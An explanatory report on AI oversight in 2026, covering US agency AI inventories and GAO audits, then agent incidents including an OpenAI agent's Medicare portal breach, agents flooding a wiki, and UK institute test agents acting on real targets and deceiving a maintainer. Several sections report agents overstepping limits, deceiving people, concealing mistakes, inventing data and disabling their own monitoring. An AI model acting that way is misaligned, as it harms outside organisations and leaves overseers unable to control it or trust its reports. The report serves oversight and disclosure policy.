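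### What happened at the American deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what reporters learned from asking 28 federal agencies about the April 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and had withdrawn four others from active use. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its published inventory showed unfinished monitoring procedures and no completed independent review.

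Some agencies reclassified their systems instead. The Department of Energy decided that two AI assistants at one of its laboratories were not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. That may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails doesn't necessarily influence important decisions. But an agency that classifies its own systems has a reason to choose the category that requires less work. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had not published an update.

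### What auditors have found

Monitoring under the OMB memo depends on agencies knowing which AI they use, and auditors have found gaps in their inventories. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. But it published its first AI inventory, required since 2020, only in March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the agency's inspector general called in September for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses.

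*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI in hundreds of ways and had not assessed the risks of some of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agency's AI inventory left out several tools for helping to build criminal cases, which officials said they had contracted for, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*. These omissions are serious because such tools could affect people's liberty. The IRS agreed to GAO's recommendations, which included checking the quality of inventory entries and making sure the list was complete.

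A complete inventory wouldn't show that anyone was monitoring the systems well. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the required information, but the entries reveal little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the tax inspector general found inconsistencies in how IRS staff recorded their checks on the data behind high-impact models. Without consistent records, an auditor can't easily tell whether staff skipped a check or failed to record it.

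In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know whether they would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified the operational risks. GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses by February 2026 and probably had more. The answers describe what officials expected to do, so the seven positive ones are weak evidence that monitoring took place.

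*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon division that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the department address the staff shortage and define the role of a council that had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed, but its officials thought the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a restructuring.

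## AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they were detected

In 2026, AI agents in development or testing acted against outside organisations several times. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it in September. In July agents run by the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government, acted against real people during a security test. The institute stopped them within an hour of noticing. OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing such events, and six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors.

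### Who noticed

The people running AI agents were not always the first to discover an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face told it several weeks later (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

OpenAI agents wrote to a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which OpenAI did not control, and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Its leadership had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters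 report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | Several weeks before OpenAI knew |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, reviewing past runs | Up to 54 days to notice, then at least 29 to tell the victim |
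| UK security test | The institute's own security team | Up to three days to notice, then an hour to stop |

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a government agency called Services Australia runs it. In November 2026 the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline, in Australian Eastern time:

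| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
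| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity offices learn of it | 92 |

The public learned of the breach from the government, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported on 24 September.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m., so even a daily check would have found the breach only after it was over.

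OpenAI found the incident by searching billions of past evaluation and training runs. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one harmless run in a million, staff would still have 2,000 false alarms to read for every 2 billion runs.

OpenAI's delay after it recorded the breach is harder to excuse, because for at least 29 days it knew, without Services Australia knowing, of a flaw in a government server that someone else could have exploited. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

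The email then went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, in line with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which staff generally follow the recipient's own procedures and favour security email addresses. Such an inbox suits a researcher who has noticed a flaw, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already exploited one, which justified telephoning someone senior.

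Services Australia's staff checked the inbox daily, so a message should have waited 24 hours at most. This one waited nearly 36, so the previous check either missed it or did not happen. The agency then took until the following Tuesday to confirm the flaw. Its caution was understandable, since anyone can write to a public inbox and claim to be OpenAI.

The agent retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted data or kept a way back in. These findings come from OpenAI's review of its own agent. Services Australia's server logs could provide a separate check if the agent could not alter them.

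Outside investigators have had less data. The security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating the wider activity of OpenAI's agents between March and September, using only public data. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report that the agents had also probed the websites of other organisations, such as the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Some records were missing or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

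### The UK institute's security test

To compare two simulated computer networks, the AI Security Institute gave seven AI models a security challenge on them in 122 runs. The institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to learn what a capable attacker could do. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond their task in 10 runs and took 19 actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

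The institute's response ran as follows:

1. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July 2026.
2. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.
3. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut internal access to the most capable models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.
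4. Over the following days, they searched the records of all 122 runs with software and had experts read them.
5. Before publishing its report in early August, the institute told GitHub, the website where much of the activity had taken place. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users involved.
6. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its work.

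In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A volunteer maintainer refused the code. The institute found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages are poor predictors of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it had left. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means, though agents broke the limits in other runs where they could have solved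 it that way.

Staff took an hour to shut everything down after the alert, but agents may have been active for 72 hours before it, so only earlier detection could have made much difference. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the institute had built nothing to watch the test as it ran. The institute also admitted that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it had been slow to reconsider as models became more capable. The US Army made a similar mistake when it ran the Patriot missile system for days without testing whether it could run that long.

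The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has made the three changes it promised:

- *Internet access.* Staff must now justify giving agents access instead of granting it by default, and controls on the network limit what agents can reach.
- *Real-time monitoring.* A monitor watches each test and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
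- *Test design.* Designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and they limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the task has a permitted solution.

Tests without internet access may underestimate what a model can do, because a real attacker has the whole internet. The AI Security Institute hopes to keep its tests realistic by controlling access in detail rather than removing it. It has also investigated why the models behaved as they did. However, the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

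Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The Medicare breach, which was over in about an hour, supports his warning.

### Keeping the monitor out of reach

In October OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In December the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

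A system should not be able to tamper with its monitor, a requirement that James Anderson's panel set for reference monitors in 1972. For an AI agent, this means running the monitor on a separate machine, under accounts that the agent cannot use. An instruction to leave the monitor alone is much weaker, because it works only if the agent follows it.

Staff also need to know when a monitor has stopped working, because a lack of alarms could mean either that the agent is behaving well or that the monitor has failed. The monitor can send a signal every minute to a third machine, which pauses the agent if the signal stops. The signal shows only that the monitor is running, so staff can also stage a harmless event each day that should set off an alarm, and check that someone receives it.

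Even a monitor the agent cannot alter may rely on evidence the agent produces. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. That reasoning is weaker evidence than records made by other systems. The institute caught its agents through network traffic, and the researchers who exposed the wiki episode used the wiki's history.

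### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means that a model's goals or actions diverge from human intentions and values. The first six reports covered behavior such as concealing mistakes, inventing data and putting files on the public internet without permission.

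Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the process. Any employee can flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other organisations | No fixed date |

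OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

These deadlines are better than none, and the first reports included much that a company might prefer not to disclose. The main objection is that OpenAI decides what qualifies. Its staff identify incidents, judge whether they count and choose the track, and its leaders hear any appeals. Outsiders cannot tell how many cases the company considered and rejected. OpenAI partly accepts this criticism, since it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

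The Medicare breach would probably have gone on the track without a deadline, because it involved another organisation. OpenAI had recorded the breach more than a month before it published the framework, but did not include it among the six cases. There was a good reason to delay telling the public, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before the framework was published, and disclosing it too early could have helped others exploit it. That reason did not justify a delay in telling Services Australia, which owned the portal. If OpenAI had given itself 12 business days from 12 August to do so, Services Australia would have heard by 28 August instead of 10 September.

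Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. That is mostly right, but OpenAI had already signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines of five days for reporting security breaches and 15 days for reporting serious harm. The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also covered reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. The September framework can cover strange or worrying behaviour that has not caused serious harm.

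### The White House accord and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Donald Trump. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

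The auditors are due a month before the standards. With nothing to audit against yet, they may spend that month learning how each company's systems and records work. That would be worthwhile if it gives them a say in what the standards require companies to record.

Auditors could look for incidents that a company has missed or left out of its reports, but a random sample of runs would probably miss them too. Election auditors can use a small random sample because a wrong outcome requires errors on many ballots. Serious incidents with agents are far rarer. If 20 of 2 billion runs contained one, a random sample of a million runs would have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

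Examining how the company searches its own records would be more productive. Suppose its staff investigated 200 suspicious cases and published 20. An auditor could read the other 180 and judge whether the company was right to leave them out. The auditor could also plant 50 artificial incidents in the records and count how many the company's software finds. If it finds 30, it probably misses many real ones too.

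Much will depend on the auditors' independence and access. The companies hire them, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Outside evaluators of AI models have also often had limited information and little time.

The UK institute depends on the companies for access to their models, though not for income. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot legally compel anyone to share a model, and they write that its early access to new models has been under threat. A tester in that position may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass a company whose next model it wants to examine. The institute did name both developers' models in its July incident report, but that report was at least as embarrassing for the institute as for the developers.

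### Self-reporting, voluntary audit and legal duty

A company that reports its own incidents already has the records and the people who understand them. Self-reporting can start immediately and cover behaviour that no legislator has thought of. But reporting an incident damages the company's reputation, and a rival that reports nothing can look safer. OpenAI disclosed the wiki episode only after outsiders had published it.

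A voluntary audit makes concealment harder because somebody outside the company sees the records. It can also begin within months, as the American timetable shows. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says government testers may bring national security expertise that companies lack. Wheatley reports that OpenAI itself has said decisions about how AI should advance need evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine. But companies can decline a voluntary audit, narrow its scope or withdraw from it.

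A legal duty applies to every company it names, including those least willing to cooperate, and a regulator can penalize companies that stay silent. But it takes longer to write, and its definitions may fit old incidents better than new ones. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute argues for developing good practice with companies first. It does not seek to mandate requirements, but says such practice could later inform formal standards. This approach is reasonable for monitoring methods, which are new and changing quickly.

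Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 incidents in a year. These figures are invented:

| Arrangement | Incidents the company detects | Incidents it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | 60 | 30 |
| Self-reporting with an audit of the records | 60 | 55 |
| A legal duty to report every incident it knows about | 40 | 40 |
| A legal duty to monitor and to report | 80 | 75 |

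In the third row, the company searches less thoroughly because anything it finds could lead to a fine. It obeys the law, but the public hears about fewer incidents than under the audit. A duty to report therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor, and someone has to check that the company is actually monitoring. Incidents that nobody detects would go unreported under any of these arrangements.

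According to Information Age, the breach led Australia to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A law could usefully require a developer that learns its agent has broken into someone else's system to tell the owner within a few days, through a monitored channel. This rule would be fairly easy to write and would not have to define misalignment. The developer could still wait to tell the public until the owner had fixed the flaw.
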